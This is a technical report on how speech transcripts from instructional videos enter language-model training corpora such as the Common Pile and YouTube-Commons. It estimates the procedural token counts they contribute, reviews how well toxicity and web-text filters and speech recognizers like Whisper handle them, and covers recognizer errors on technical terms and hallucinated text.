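The evidence is weaker for the collections built for language models. The dataset card for Common Pile's *Creative Commons YouTube* lists lectures, tutorials, reviews, video essays, speeches and vlogs but gives no counts. Kandpal and colleagues say that tutorials and hobbies are poorly represented in the Common Pile as a whole, and suggest this as a possible reason why a model trained on it scored 39.9 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while a model trained on ordinary web pages scored 48.2. The transcripts were less than half a percent of the mix, so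 the result is very weak evidence of what they contain.

Transcripts of instructional videos also contain text that isn't instruction. HowTo100M has about 510 words of speech per video. Huang and colleagues also used Recipe1M, a set of about a million written recipes with about 138 words of instructions per recipe. For YouCook2, a smaller set of cooking videos, annotators summarized each video in an average of 7.7 steps of 8.8 words, or 68 words in all. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a narrator seems to need several times as many words as a recipe writer to describe a procedure.

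Some of the extra words explain why a step matters or what can go wrong, which can be more useful than the recipe. Others are unrelated talk or requests to subscribe. Miech and colleagues inspected 400 caption lines alongside the few seconds of video they accompany. Only 51 percent of the lines mentioned at least one object or action visible on the screen. Speakers often describe a step before or after they perform it, so the share of lines about the task is probably higher.

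### Transcripts that arrive as web pages

Transcripts that websites publish beside their recordings enter a corpus as web text, so readers can't tell from the list of sources that they began as speech. Kandpal and colleagues found such material in old copies of wikis and removed sites that appeared to consist of song lyrics or transcripts copied without permission. They did so because of the licenses, and a developer with looser rules would have kept those sites.

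One could count such pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. They collected a million labels from a cheaper model, then had a large language model label 80,000 pages, and trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. Transcripts are a separate format from tutorials, which include recipes.

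Wettig and colleagues merged rare kinds of page into larger categories so that every category would contain a reasonable amount of text. Transcripts kept their own category, which suggests that they make up more than a trace of the web. A million hours of video, the amount OpenAI reportedly transcribed, would probably yield at most 12 billion tokens, or one token in 3,000 of a 36-trillion-token corpus. If transcripts on ordinary web pages make up a larger share than that, they contribute more transcribed speech than the million hours of video would. However, many of those pages would be interviews, speeches and podcasts, and perhaps few would teach a task.

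The format labels can't separate instructional transcripts from other transcripts, because each page has only one format. If the baker's website prints the text of the bread lesson, the classifier must label it either a transcript or a tutorial. But each page also has a topic label, so a researcher could count the transcripts under "Home & Hobbies" and read a sample of them. This would take little work, because Wettig and colleagues have released the labeled corpus. Searching for transcript websites by name would be much less effective, because the corpus contains 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones.

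The same research gives developers a reason to add more instructional text of every kind. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of formats to predict which mixture would improve a larger model's test scores. The mixture predicted to work best for HellaSwag contained a far larger share of tutorials than the web does. Choosing a mixture to suit both HellaSwag and a test of academic knowledge raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 53.4 percent. A developer who adopts such a mixture increases the share of written how-to pages and of any transcripts that the classifier labeled as tutorials.

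### An estimate of procedural tokens

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many procedural tokens a developer would get from transcribing a million hours of video. The estimate depends on three assumptions, each with a wide range.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in an hour of instructional video | 6,200 | 12,000 |
| Share of the hours that are instructional | 16% | 71% |
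| Share of the instructional tokens that describe steps | 50% | 90% |
| **Procedural tokens in a million hours** | **0.5 billion** | **7.7 billion** |

The low figure for tokens per hour comes from HowTo100M, and the high one assumes someone talks the whole time. The instructional shares come from the two hand counts, which measured shares of videos, but they are used here as shares of hours.

The third assumption is the least certain, because nobody has measured it directly. The low value is close to the 51 percent of caption lines that matched the picture. The high value leaves room for little besides greetings and farewells. Huang and colleagues had annotators divide about 8,000 instructional videos into steps, and about 11 percent of the resulting segments were introductions.

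The estimate is between 0.001 and 0.02 percent of 36 trillion tokens. The top of the range is unlikely for demonstrations of physical tasks, because it combines the high how-to share of HowTo100M with nearly twice as much speech per hour as those videos contain. Using HowTo100M's 6,200 tokens an hour with the other two high values gives about 4 billion tokens. Deduplication and quality filtering would reduce this further.

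The same two shares, applied to the YouTube part of the Common Pile, give between 0.4 and 3 billion procedural tokens. That is 0.04 to 0.3 percent of the Common Pile's training mix of about a trillion tokens, a far larger share than a million hours would make up in a corpus the size of Qwen3's. Neither estimate includes transcripts collected as web pages.

None of the counts measures hazardous material, and the share of how-to videos doesn't indicate how many videos on YouTube teach something dangerous. Miech and colleagues chose everyday physical tasks, such as cooking and crafts, and three of their twelve subject categories supply 83 percent of the videos.

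### Why a small share can still matter

A few billion tokens of transcripts are probably too few to affect what a model trained on tens of trillions learns about common subjects. The web has so many written recipes for white bread that a model would learn how to make it without transcripts.

For rare knowledge, how often and how clearly the training text explains something matters more than the explanations' share of the whole corpus. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which large language models learned about an unfamiliar field from a relatively small amount of text on it. As a hypothetical example, a fault in an old radio can be repaired by soldering in one extra part, and the repair is described in one forum post and demonstrated in ten hobbyists' videos. At 1,600 tokens each, the ten transcripts would make up less than a billionth of a 36-trillion-token corpus, but they would be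 ten of the eleven explanations from which the model could learn the repair.

Filtering can make transcripts even more important. In the sourdough example, suppose the corpus contains 1,000 written documents and 20 transcripts that teach sourdough. If the hazard filter removes 95 percent of the written documents but only half of the transcripts, 50 written documents and 10 transcripts remain. Transcripts were 2 percent of the sourdough lessons before filtering and are 17 percent afterward. These removal rates are invented, but the effect would occur with any filter that works better on written documents than on transcripts.

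Transcripts leave out whatever a speaker shows on camera but doesn't describe. Many videos also repeat instructions that the speaker found on a website, and the written version of those is probably in the corpus already. The number of hours or tokens is therefore less important than how often an instructional video explains something that no web page does. A researcher could estimate this by taking a random sample of instructional transcripts and searching a large web corpus for the same steps.

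## Which filters open datasets apply to transcripts

The Common Pile provides the clearest public record of how transcripts are filtered, because Kandpal and colleagues list the filtering steps for each source. Their transcripts went through most of the same steps as their web pages, except those that judge how well a text is written. Neither the transcripts nor the web pages went through a hazard filter.

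### How the Common Pile chose its sources

YouTube lets uploaders release a video under CC BY, a license that allows anyone to reuse it if they credit the author. Some people attach the license to videos they don't own, which Kandpal and colleagues call license laundering. To avoid this, they hand-picked channels that consistently publish their own openly licensed videos containing speech.

The team chose websites in a similar way. Software searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with an open license, but the license on a page may cover only one photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where the license covered all of it. For both websites and channels, the team checked who owned the material but not whether it was accurate or safe.

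### The steps side by side

An appendix to the paper shows that not every source went through all of the filters, which is easy to miss because the main text describes them in general terms. Transcripts went through the toxicity classifiers, for example, but papers from PubMed did not. The table below combines the appendix with the team's description of how they collected the web pages.

| Step | Web pages | YouTube transcripts |
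|---|---|---|
| Rules derived from C4 | Yes | Not listed |
| Gopher rules | Yes | Not listed |
| Language identification | Keep if English score is above 0.5 | Same |
| Quality classifier | Keep if score is above 0.0001 | No |
| Minimum length | 100 | 100 |
| Unigram likelihood filter | No | No |
| Toxicity classifiers | Threshold of 0.1 | Same |
| Removal of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of near-duplicates | Within the web pages, then across all sources | Across all sources |
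| Hazard filter | No | No |

The appendix gives the toxicity threshold as "> 0.1", in the same format as the language threshold. This must mean that the team removed documents scoring above 0.1, because otherwise the filter would have kept only the abusive ones.

In the last stage of filtering, the only difference between the two sources is that web pages go through a quality classifier and transcripts don't. The classifier comes from DataComp-LM, a project that compares ways of selecting training text, and Kandpal and colleagues set its threshold extremely low so that it would remove only noisy pages. Leaving it out for transcripts probably changed little. The C4 and Gopher rules, which the team applied when they first collected the web pages, could have made more of a difference.

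The unigram likelihood filter was meant for scanned books and similar documents, where software that reads printed letters can produce strings that aren't words. It looks up how common each word is in a large reference corpus and ignores word order. The score is presumably the average

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)$$

where *n* is the number of words and $p(w_i)$ is the frequency of the *i*-th word. The team removed documents scoring below −20. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical word occurring about twice in a billion words, so only a document made up largely of gibberish would fail.

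This filter would have caught few speech recognition errors even if the team had used it on the transcripts. A recognizer that gets "dough" wrong usually outputs another real word, such as "doe", which hardly changes the average. A scanner that gets the same word wrong might output "d0ugb", which the filter is designed to penalize.

The personal data step has the opposite problem, because it depends on how the recognizer writes speech. It uses regular expressions, which match text of a particular form, to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with labels. If the baker says her email address aloud and the recognizer writes "orders at breadshop dot com", the pattern misses it because there is no @ sign. It also misses a phone number written out in words.

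### How much the filters removed

Filtering reduced the number of web pages by 87 percent, from 51.1 million to 6.9 million, but the number of transcripts by only 12 percent. Duplicates may explain much of the loss of web pages, because the same page often appears in several Common Crawl snapshots. Kandpal and colleagues give only the totals before and after filtering, so we can't conclude that transcripts are cleaner than web pages or that the quality classifier accounts for the difference.

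The team removed 131,588 transcripts containing 2.9 GB of text. These averaged about 22 kilobytes each, compared with 18.6 kilobytes for the transcripts they kept, so very short clips can't account for most of the lost text. The likelier causes are speech in other languages, duplicates and the toxicity classifiers, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Foodista, a recipe site in the Common Pile, is a rough comparison. It went through the language and length filters but not the quality or toxicity classifiers, and it lost 9 percent of its documents. A 12 percent loss of transcripts could therefore occur even if the toxicity classifiers removed very few of them.

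### Why toxicity classifiers don't find hazards

The two toxicity classifiers were trained on the Jigsaw Toxic Comment dataset, which contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. People labeled the comments for general toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity. None of these labels concerns technical knowledge. Even the "threat" label is for comments that threaten somebody, and a person can explain how to do something dangerous without threatening anyone.

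Both classifiers use fastText, a fast and simple method that learns from individual words and, optionally, short sequences of words. With two possible labels, its score comes down to

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x_i)\right)$$

Here $v(x_i)$ is the weight the classifier learned for the *i*-th word or sequence, *n* is the number of words or sequences, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Words have higher weights if they are more common in abusive comments than in polite ones.

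The developer in the earlier example could not use this filter to keep sourdough lessons out of the corpus. A viewer's comment calling the baker an idiot would get a high score, but a calm explanation of how to feed a sourdough starter would get a low one, because words like "flour", "water" and "overnight" are not insults. A lesson on white bread would get about the same score as the sourdough lesson, so no threshold could separate them. Making the filter stricter would remove more transcripts in which bakers speak angrily, whatever kind of bread they make.

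The formula also makes long transcripts harder to judge, even for abuse. In a transcript of 1,200 words, one swear word contributes less than a thousandth of the average. A classifier that scores the whole transcript may miss the word, while one that scores each sentence would probably catch it.

The Common Pile therefore has no step that would remove a hazardous lesson for its content if the lesson is politely spoken. This is true of all its sources, not just the transcripts. In a post announcing the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues argue that there are no best practices for filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, because none of the companies that warn about such knowledge have disclosed how they filter it. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI had already mentioned classifiers for this purpose for GPT-4o, though not in enough detail for anyone to copy them. A detailed two-stage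 hazard filter appeared in August 2025, after the Common Pile.

The same post says that harm from AI-generated intimate images is far better substantiated than harm from sharing information about weapons. Kandpal and colleagues don't give this as their reason for having no hazard filter, but it suggests they didn't consider such a filter a priority.

### A bread lesson under the rules for web pages

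Other developers may run transcripts through the same rules as web pages, and transcripts that websites publish will go through those rules anyway. Suppose the baker says:

> So we've got our dough here, and it's been in the bowl for about forty minutes. You can see that it's nearly doubled. Now I'm going to tip it out and knock the air out of it, just gently. Don't worry if it sticks. Put a bit of flour on your hands, and fold it over, like that, and then again.

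C4 is a web corpus that Google researchers built to train the T5 model. Its best-known rule keeps a line of text only if it ends in a period, a question mark, an exclamation mark or a closing quotation mark. The rule works well for removing menus and buttons from web pages. If the recognizer writes the excerpt above as a single line with punctuation, the line ends in a period and the rule keeps it. Without punctuation, the line ends in "again" and the rule removes the whole excerpt.

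Even a punctuated transcript loses most of its text if it is laid out as captions, with a line break every few words. At eight words to a line, the excerpt has eight lines, and only the two that end in a period survive: "been in the bowl for about forty minutes." and "like that, and then again." C4 also requires a minimum number of sentences on a page, so it would discard these fragments too if nothing else remained. A full-length video would leave enough fragments to pass, and the model would then train on a text with most of its steps missing.

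The Gopher rules are much kinder to speech. They come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, and they check simple statistics of the whole document:

- The document must have between 50 and 100,000 words. The excerpt has 61.
- The average word must be 3 to 10 characters long. The excerpt averages 3.6 without punctuation marks and 3.8 with them, fairly close to the lower limit, since people tend to use short words when they talk.
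- At least 80 percent of the words must contain a letter. In the excerpt, all of them do.
- The document must contain at least two of eight common words. The excerpt has five: "the", "to", "of", "and" and "that".
- There are limits on hash signs, ellipses and bullet points, none of which occur in the excerpt.

None of these results depends on whether the recognizer adds punctuation, so both versions pass. Gopher also has rules against repetition, which could be useful for transcripts. One rule allows at most 15 percent of a text to lie in repeated five-word sequences. If Whisper gets stuck in a loop and fills 300 words of a 1,200-word transcript with the same phrase, about a quarter of the text is repetition, which is well over the limit. Kandpal and colleagues list these rules only for web pages, so a loop that got past Whisper's own checks could have stayed in the Common Pile. However,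 the same rule could also reject lessons that repeat words for good reason, such as a knitting lesson in which the speaker counts out every row.

Their C4-derived rules would have mattered less for the bread lesson. They don't mention C4's rule on line endings, and the rules they do name target pages that contain the word "JavaScript", the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or curly braces. A speech recognizer is unlikely to output a curly brace, but a lecturer on web programming will certainly say "JavaScript". The word may be the subject of the lecture, whereas on a web page it is often part of a message asking the reader to turn JavaScript on.

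An educational-quality classifier is harder to predict because it learns its criteria from examples. To make the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier, researchers at Hugging Face had a language model rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. They kept pages that scored at least 3, a score meant for material that introduces ideas from a school curriculum. The bread excerpt would probably score below 3, with or without punctuation, because it isn't about a school subject. A lecture on the biology of yeast might pass. Someone would have to run the classifier on both to find out.

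Wettig and colleagues provide some evidence that these classifiers respond strongly to the type of page. They measured the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu keeps, then reproduced that mix without using the classifier to choose individual pages. This retained up to 84 percent of the classifier's improvement in test scores. The DataComp-LM classifier also favored certain formats, but copying its mix worked considerably worse, so it seems to depend more on differences between pages of the same type. A classifier like FineWeb-Edu's could keep or remove many transcripts because they are transcripts, or because of their topic, however clear the individual lesson is.

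| Version of the excerpt | C4 line-ending rule | Gopher rules | Educational-quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuated, on one line | Keeps it | Keep it | Probably removes it |
| No punctuation, on one line | Removes it | Keep it | Probably removes it |
| Punctuated, in caption lines | Keeps two lines of eight | Keep it | Probably removes it |

All three methods would treat an equally fluent lesson on sourdough the same way as the lesson on white bread. They might exclude a hazardous transcript from a corpus, but only by accident, for example because it had no periods. That protection disappears when a developer switches to a recognizer that adds punctuation.

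### YouTube-Commons and Common Corpus

YouTube-Commons, the other large open dataset of transcripts, has much less documentation. The release post from Pleias doesn't describe a filter for quality, toxicity or hazards. A copy of the dataset card lists the number of channels as 721,136 but mentions no filter.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes several cleaning steps for the two-trillion-token collection that includes these transcripts, but the main text doesn't specify which steps were applied to them. The reasons given for each step suggest that the team designed most of them with other sources in mind.

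Langlais and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier called Celadon because many of the books and newspapers in Common Corpus are at least 80 years old and contain language that is now unacceptable. They describe the pipeline as a filter for public domain text. Stasenko, in *Announcing Common Corpus*, adds that Pleias needed its own classifier because the collection is multilingual and contains scanning errors. Transcripts are also multilingual and contain their own kinds of errors, so Celadon might be a reasonable choice for them. But according to the AI Alliance, Pleias curated each dataset individually, so the transcripts may not have gone through the filter.

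The team's approach to duplicates also suits libraries better than YouTube. They found very few duplicates in early tests, which they attribute to large institutions having good reason not to digitize the same text twice. YouTube uploaders have no such reason to avoid copying. The team also removed duplicates by comparing PDF metadata, which videos don't have. The team says that the data in Common Corpus was never machine-translated, but YouTube-Commons includes automatic translations of nearly all its videos. Either the team left those translations out or the statement doesn't hold for the transcripts.

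The personal data step is the most likely to have covered every source, because Langlais and colleagues don't limit it to a particular one. They used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, and replaced what it found with realistic but invented values. With its standard settings, Presidio identified only 55 to 60 percent of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write the numbers in many ways. Extra patterns raised this to 85 percent. Speech adds more variation, so the rate for transcripts may well be lower.

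Pleias has since begun to replace the transcripts. Pleias' *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons*, a dataset card whose sample includes videos from 2026, calls YouTube's own transcripts "frequently faulty" and says the new ones come from a state-of-the-art recognizer. The card describes no content filter for the new version either, but better transcripts would help a developer add one. They could also change what the web rules remove. YouTube's automatic captions have often lacked punctuation, so C4's line-ending rule could delete much of the old version and keep most of the new one.

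These are two versions of one dataset and a corpus that contains it, all from the same company. Together with the Common Pile, they show the practices of only two teams.

### What choosing channels can and cannot do

Selecting channels by hand has an advantage over using a text classifier because it doesn't depend on the transcript. A person can see a channel's titles, pictures and usual type of video. If a developer excluded a sourdough channel, its lessons would stay out of the corpus even if the recognizer misspelled "sourdough" in every one. The decision also covers videos with almost no speech, whose transcripts would contain very little text to classify.

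A person who approves a channel hasn't watched all of its videos. The Common Pile has about 560 videos per channel, and one person watching nonstop would need more than 50 years to get through all 470,000 hours. A respected baking school may have hundreds of lessons on white bread and a few on sourdough, and approving its channel brings in all of them. Careful selection could make this problem worse, because the most usable instructions are likely to be on channels with knowledgeable, well-organized teachers.

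Selection also can't guarantee anything the selectors weren't looking for. Kandpal and colleagues looked for original speech with a valid license, though the Common Pile dataset card warns that some videos may still have the wrong license. The selection criteria would not have excluded a channel that teaches something dangerous. A developer could add a criterion for this, but would then have to decide what to do about a university channel with thousands of harmless lectures and two worrying ones.

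The method is also hard to extend to a larger collection. At five minutes per channel, checking the Common Pile's 2,000 channels would take one person about a month of full-time work. YouTube-Commons has 721,136 channels, with an average of only four or five videos each, and checking them at the same speed would take about 30 years.

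## How accurately recognizers transcribe technical narration

On clear English narration, good recognizers get about one word in every ten to twenty wrong. They get technical terms wrong several times as often, and those terms usually identify the lesson's topic.

### Error rates on online video and lectures

The test closest to how-to video is small. Wojnar and colleagues ran Whisper's large model on YouTube videos and found a median word error rate (WER) of 4.5 percent for ten videos in the "Howto & Style" category and 3.6 percent for nine educational videos. They selected popular videos that already had subtitles, so the sound was probably better than average.

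*A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee, 2023) compared two machine transcripts of 9,860 technical lectures by 332 Indian university teachers with the published transcripts. Whisper had a median word error rate of 11.8 percent, against about 14.5 percent for YouTube's automatic captions. The study used one of the smallest Whisper models, so a pipeline with a larger model should do better. The two recognizers usually did poorly on the same lectures (the correlation was 0.81), which suggests that some recordings are hard for any software.

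Google has tested its research models on popular YouTube videos. Soltau and colleagues reached a word error rate of 13.4 percent in 2016, and Li, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Speech Foundation Models*, reported 13.6 to 14.3 percent on 11 hours of hand-transcribed video. The two test sets differ, so comparing these figures doesn't show whether recognition improved between 2016 and 2023.

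The best source on current accuracy is the leaderboard that Srivastav and colleagues maintain. In March 2026, the lowest average word error rate on clips of up to 30 seconds was 5.42 percent, and Whisper large-v3's was 7.44 percent. Both the best system and Whisper did worse on longer recordings, which are closer in length to a lesson. Those recordings are earnings calls, interviews and TED talks, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy on videos in which somebody talks while working.

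| Speech tested | Recognizer | Year | WER | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 296 YouTube videos, 25 hours | Google research model | 2016 | 13.4% | Soltau and colleagues |
| Popular YouTube videos, 11 hours | Google research models | 2023 | 13.6–14.3% | Li and colleagues |
| 10 how-to videos | Whisper large | 2023 | 4.5% (median) | Wojnar and colleagues |
| 9,860 technical lectures | Whisper base.en | 2023 | 11.8% (median) | Rai and colleagues |
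| Long English recordings | Whisper large-v3 | 2026 | 11.2% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Long English recordings | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2026 | 7.32% | Srivastav and colleagues |

### Why the average hides the important words

Suppose a baker says, "Stir the levain into the flour and water, cover the bowl, and leave it on the counter until tomorrow morning." A levain is a sourdough starter. If the recognizer writes "van" for "levain", it has made one error in 20 words, a word error rate (WER) of 5 percent. The other 19 words could describe many doughs that rest overnight, so the transcript no longer shows that this one is sourdough.

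A full lesson would probably mention the levain several times. If there were six mentions and the recognizer had an independent 50 percent chance of missing each one, it would miss all six in fewer than 2 percent of lessons. But the same speaker says the same unfamiliar word each time, so one mistake makes the next more likely.

Sinhamahapatra and Niehues (2025), in *Do Slides Help?*, measured errors on domain-specific words in ten talks from a 2022 computational linguistics conference, divided into two sets of about an hour each. They counted a word as domain-specific if it never occurred in a large collection of general talks.

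| Recognizer | Set 1: all words | Set 1: domain terms | Set 2: all words | Set 2: domain terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.8% | 24.6% | 13.5% | 45.7% |
| SALMONN | 17.4% | 38.4% | 20.3% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 7.0% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 45.7% |

In the second set, Whisper missed 126 of 276 domain terms. An hour of speech has about 9,000 words, so those errors contribute only about 1.4 points to the WER of 13.5 percent. A recognizer that transcribed every term correctly but was otherwise no better would still have a WER of about 12 percent, and the improvement could be easy to overlook on a leaderboard.

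These terms may be harder to transcribe than most. Some are names that researchers had recently coined, such as KinyaBERT, a language model, and these probably appeared less often in the recognizer's training data than a much older term like "soldering flux."

Other tests show a similar gap. In *MUSCAT* (2026), a set of conversations about scientific papers, Whisper's error rate on special terms was about 3.5 times its overall WER. *PAREDA* (2026) covers research discussions among speakers with different accents and reports an average error rate of 45.8 percent on 54 technical terms, against 7.6 percent on common grammatical words. That average weights each term equally, however often it was spoken. Across all occurrences, Whisper's smallest model got 35 of 117 technical words wrong, or 30 percent, and about 6 percent of the grammatical ones. Larger models should make fewer errors of both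 kinds.

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers the widest comparison across subjects, based on 690 hours of YouTube speech transcribed by people. On English domain terms, Microsoft's Azure recognizer had an error rate of 7.8 percent in the humanities, 14.9 percent in medicine, 18.5 percent in biotechnology and 28.6 percent in artificial intelligence. The choice of recognizer can matter even more than the subject. On Chinese medical terms, Whisper large-v3 got 42.2 percent of the characters wrong, while FunASR-Realtime, a newer Chinese system, got 8.7 percent wrong. Tu and colleagues preferred spontaneous conversation and excluded recordings that were mostly scripted or narrated, so error rates would probably be lower for a well-rehearsed lesson.

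Some researchers now report a separate score for names and terms. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses the entity error rate:

$$\mathrm{EER} = 1 - \frac{\text{entities transcribed without any error}}{\text{entities spoken}}$$

*ContextASR-Bench* (2025) uses two scores for entities, which are names and technical terms. One measures wrong words within entities, and the other measures entities that the recognizer failed to capture whole, so a three-word term with one wrong word counts as a miss. Either score would show the loss of "levain" much more clearly than WER does.

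### Wrong words, numbers and missing passages

Substitutions are the most common type of error. In the lectures Rai and colleagues tested, Whisper's median rates per hundred words were 5.5 substitutions, 3.5 insertions and 2.0 deletions.

Recognizers often replace a rare term with common words that sound like it. In one of the conference talks, the speaker mentioned Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and the recognizer wrote "Kenya Rwandan", which also split one word into two. In the same talk, it transcribed "KinyaBERT" as "Kenya-Birth".

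Spelling can also vary between transcripts or within one. The transcript of one lesson may contain "sourdough", "sour dough" and "sour-dough". Some of this variation is random. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) found that two Whisper runs on the same audio with the same settings generally give slightly different transcripts.

Numbers cause two problems. The recognizer may write a number in a different form, such as "three" for "3", which doesn't change the meaning but counts as an error unless the testers normalize the text. One of Soltau and colleagues' models wrote numbers as words. Its WER was 14.8 percent against ordinary written transcripts and 12.0 percent after they converted those transcripts to spoken form, so notation alone accounted for 2.8 percentage points. The recognizer may also write the wrong value, such as "fourteen" for "forty". None of the tests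 described here scores wrong values separately, so they don't show how often a baking time or a soldering temperature is transcribed incorrectly.

Recognizers also drop whole passages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared nine setups for dictation, one of which had a WER of 61.1 percent on whispered speech, almost entirely because of missing words. Another setup, which transcribed segments cut at the speaker's pauses, missed only 1.8 percent of whispered words, although the two also differed in other ways. People rarely whisper in instructional videos, but a baker who turns away from the microphone to open the oven may be nearly as quiet. If the recognizer drops one 20-word sentence from a 1,200-word transcript, the WER rises by less than two percentage points, even if that sentence gave the oven temperature. *Beyond Word Error Rate* recommends reporting wrong, missing and extra words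 separately for this reason.

### Text that nobody spoke

The best-known study of invented text is *Careless Whisper* (2024). Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used nearly 40 hours of speech from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. They then checked by hand the segments where the two runs gave different extra text, and found invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. The rate was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent for the others. They classed 38 percent of the affected transcripts as harmful, for example because the invented text described violence or gave a person a made-up illness.

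In one example, a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and one run of Whisper continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." This is a plausible recipe step, but the speaker wasn't giving a recipe. Other transcripts ended with thanks to viewers for watching.

The method probably missed some cases, because it didn't count text that Whisper invented identically in both runs. Whisper invented text more often in segments with a larger share of silence or background noise. This matters for demonstrations, where a speaker may work for minutes without talking.

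By December 2023 Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, a drop that Koenecke and colleagues attribute to an update. They also ran the segments, which they had picked because Whisper failed on them, through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable problem and concluded that it was specific to OpenAI, though segments picked this way couldn't reveal where the other services fail. Newer systems built on language models also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR produced words for 25.2 percent of recordings that contained only noise, and FunASR for 29.3 percent.

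Whisper still produces text for most audio that contains no speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on silence, music and other sounds without a voice. It produced words for 61.9 percent of the silent clips, 97.0 percent of the music and 89.9 percent of the other sounds. If a lone period counts as output, the rate was 100 percent for all three. Zolkepli turned off Whisper's built-in retry, which runs when the output looks wrong, so the standard software may do better than these figures suggest. Published rates vary a great deal because tests differ in what they count as output, which sounds they use and how they configure the model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3 percent for the same model, from a 2025 test.

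Removing silence and music before transcription avoids most of this. Zolkepli found signs of invented text in 54.7 percent of a collection of unedited YouTube clips, but in only 0.41 percent of a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut to speech. The collections also differ in other ways, and his search only caught long repetitions and words where a speech detector found no voice. It would have missed the softened butter if Whisper had added it during a segment that contained speech. Still, the gap is so large that speech detection is probably the most useful safeguard a pipeline can have.

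Researchers have also tried to change Whisper or clean up its output:

- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the model's internal signals as it ran. This reduced invention on non-speech from 86.9 to 27.3 percent for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.
- *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 percent with no loss of accuracy.
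- *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes a simpler approach and collects the phrases Whisper invents most often, so that software can delete them afterward. This also deletes a real "thanks for watching", which hardly matters in a training corpus, but it can't catch an invented sentence that isn't on the list.

A model trained to ignore sounds without speech can also miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper, trained on such sounds, produced words for only 16.7 percent of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 percent for the model it came from. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and the same phrases spoken aloud. His best version produced words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the phrases. It still produced words for nearly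 half of a set of real recordings without voices.

### Accents, languages and noise

Whisper's accuracy depends heavily on who is speaking. In the tests that Radford and colleagues published in 2022, its large-v2 model had a word error rate of 3.5 percent on TED talks and 19.6 percent on interviews with African American speakers. The gaps remain in newer models. Tu and colleagues measured error rates of 7.9 percent for Whisper large-v3 on Indian English and 27.2 percent on Scottish English, and no system they tested got below 23.7 percent on the Scottish recordings.

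Error rates are much higher for many languages, and standard tests understate them. On recordings of people reading sentences aloud, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 7.7 percent in Malay and 11.0 percent in Egyptian Arabic. On YouTube speech, its WER was 46.2 percent in Malay and 69.8 percent in Egyptian Arabic. A transcript with the latter error rate may be too garbled to learn from. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* found error rates mostly between 25 and 30 percent on videos in seven languages, before any extra training. In Japanese, most of the errors were missing text.

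Rai and colleagues found that the slowest lecturers had the highest error rates, mainly because of extra words in the transcript. Lecturers with the longest careers also had higher error rates than their colleagues, perhaps because they used more filler words and wrote on blackboards, which makes noise. Engineering lectures had a slightly higher median WER than other subjects, 12.2 percent compared with 11.0 percent. Overlapping voices are less of a concern in a lesson with one narrator than in a cooking show with two hosts, which is closer to a meeting. Zolkepli found signs of invented text in 2.9 percent of clips from meetings, about seven times the rate for podcasts and YouTube videos trimmed to speech.

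### Term lists, slides and language models

Whisper accepts a text prompt along with the audio, and developers can use the prompt to supply difficult words. *Stan* (2026) describes an assistant for a university thermodynamics course whose developers supplied terms such as "fugacity" and "Clausius-Clapeyron". They report that recognition of the course's vocabulary improved substantially.

Piskala (2025) reports a less encouraging result in *PROFASR-BENCH*. Prompts about the speaker and the field barely changed the average WER of Whisper and another recognizer on speech from finance, medicine, law and technology. The two results may be compatible, since fixing a few terms has little effect on an average. But WER barely changed even when the prompt contained the correct transcript, which is hard to explain unless the recognizers make little use of prompts.

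Slides seem to help more, at least if the recognizer has been trained to use them. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues had a language model write slides to go with existing recordings, then trained a recognizer on the pairs. Its WER fell by about 34 percent in relative terms, and its error rate on domain-specific words fell by about 35 percent. A pipeline that keeps only the audio loses the information on the slides.

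Developers can also build the vocabulary into the recognizer. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting specialist terms and training the model on synthetic speech that contains them. It reports gains in 15 fields on an internal test set, but notes that other changes to the model may have contributed. Anyone using such a recognizer for bulk transcription gets the benefit without supplying a list of terms.

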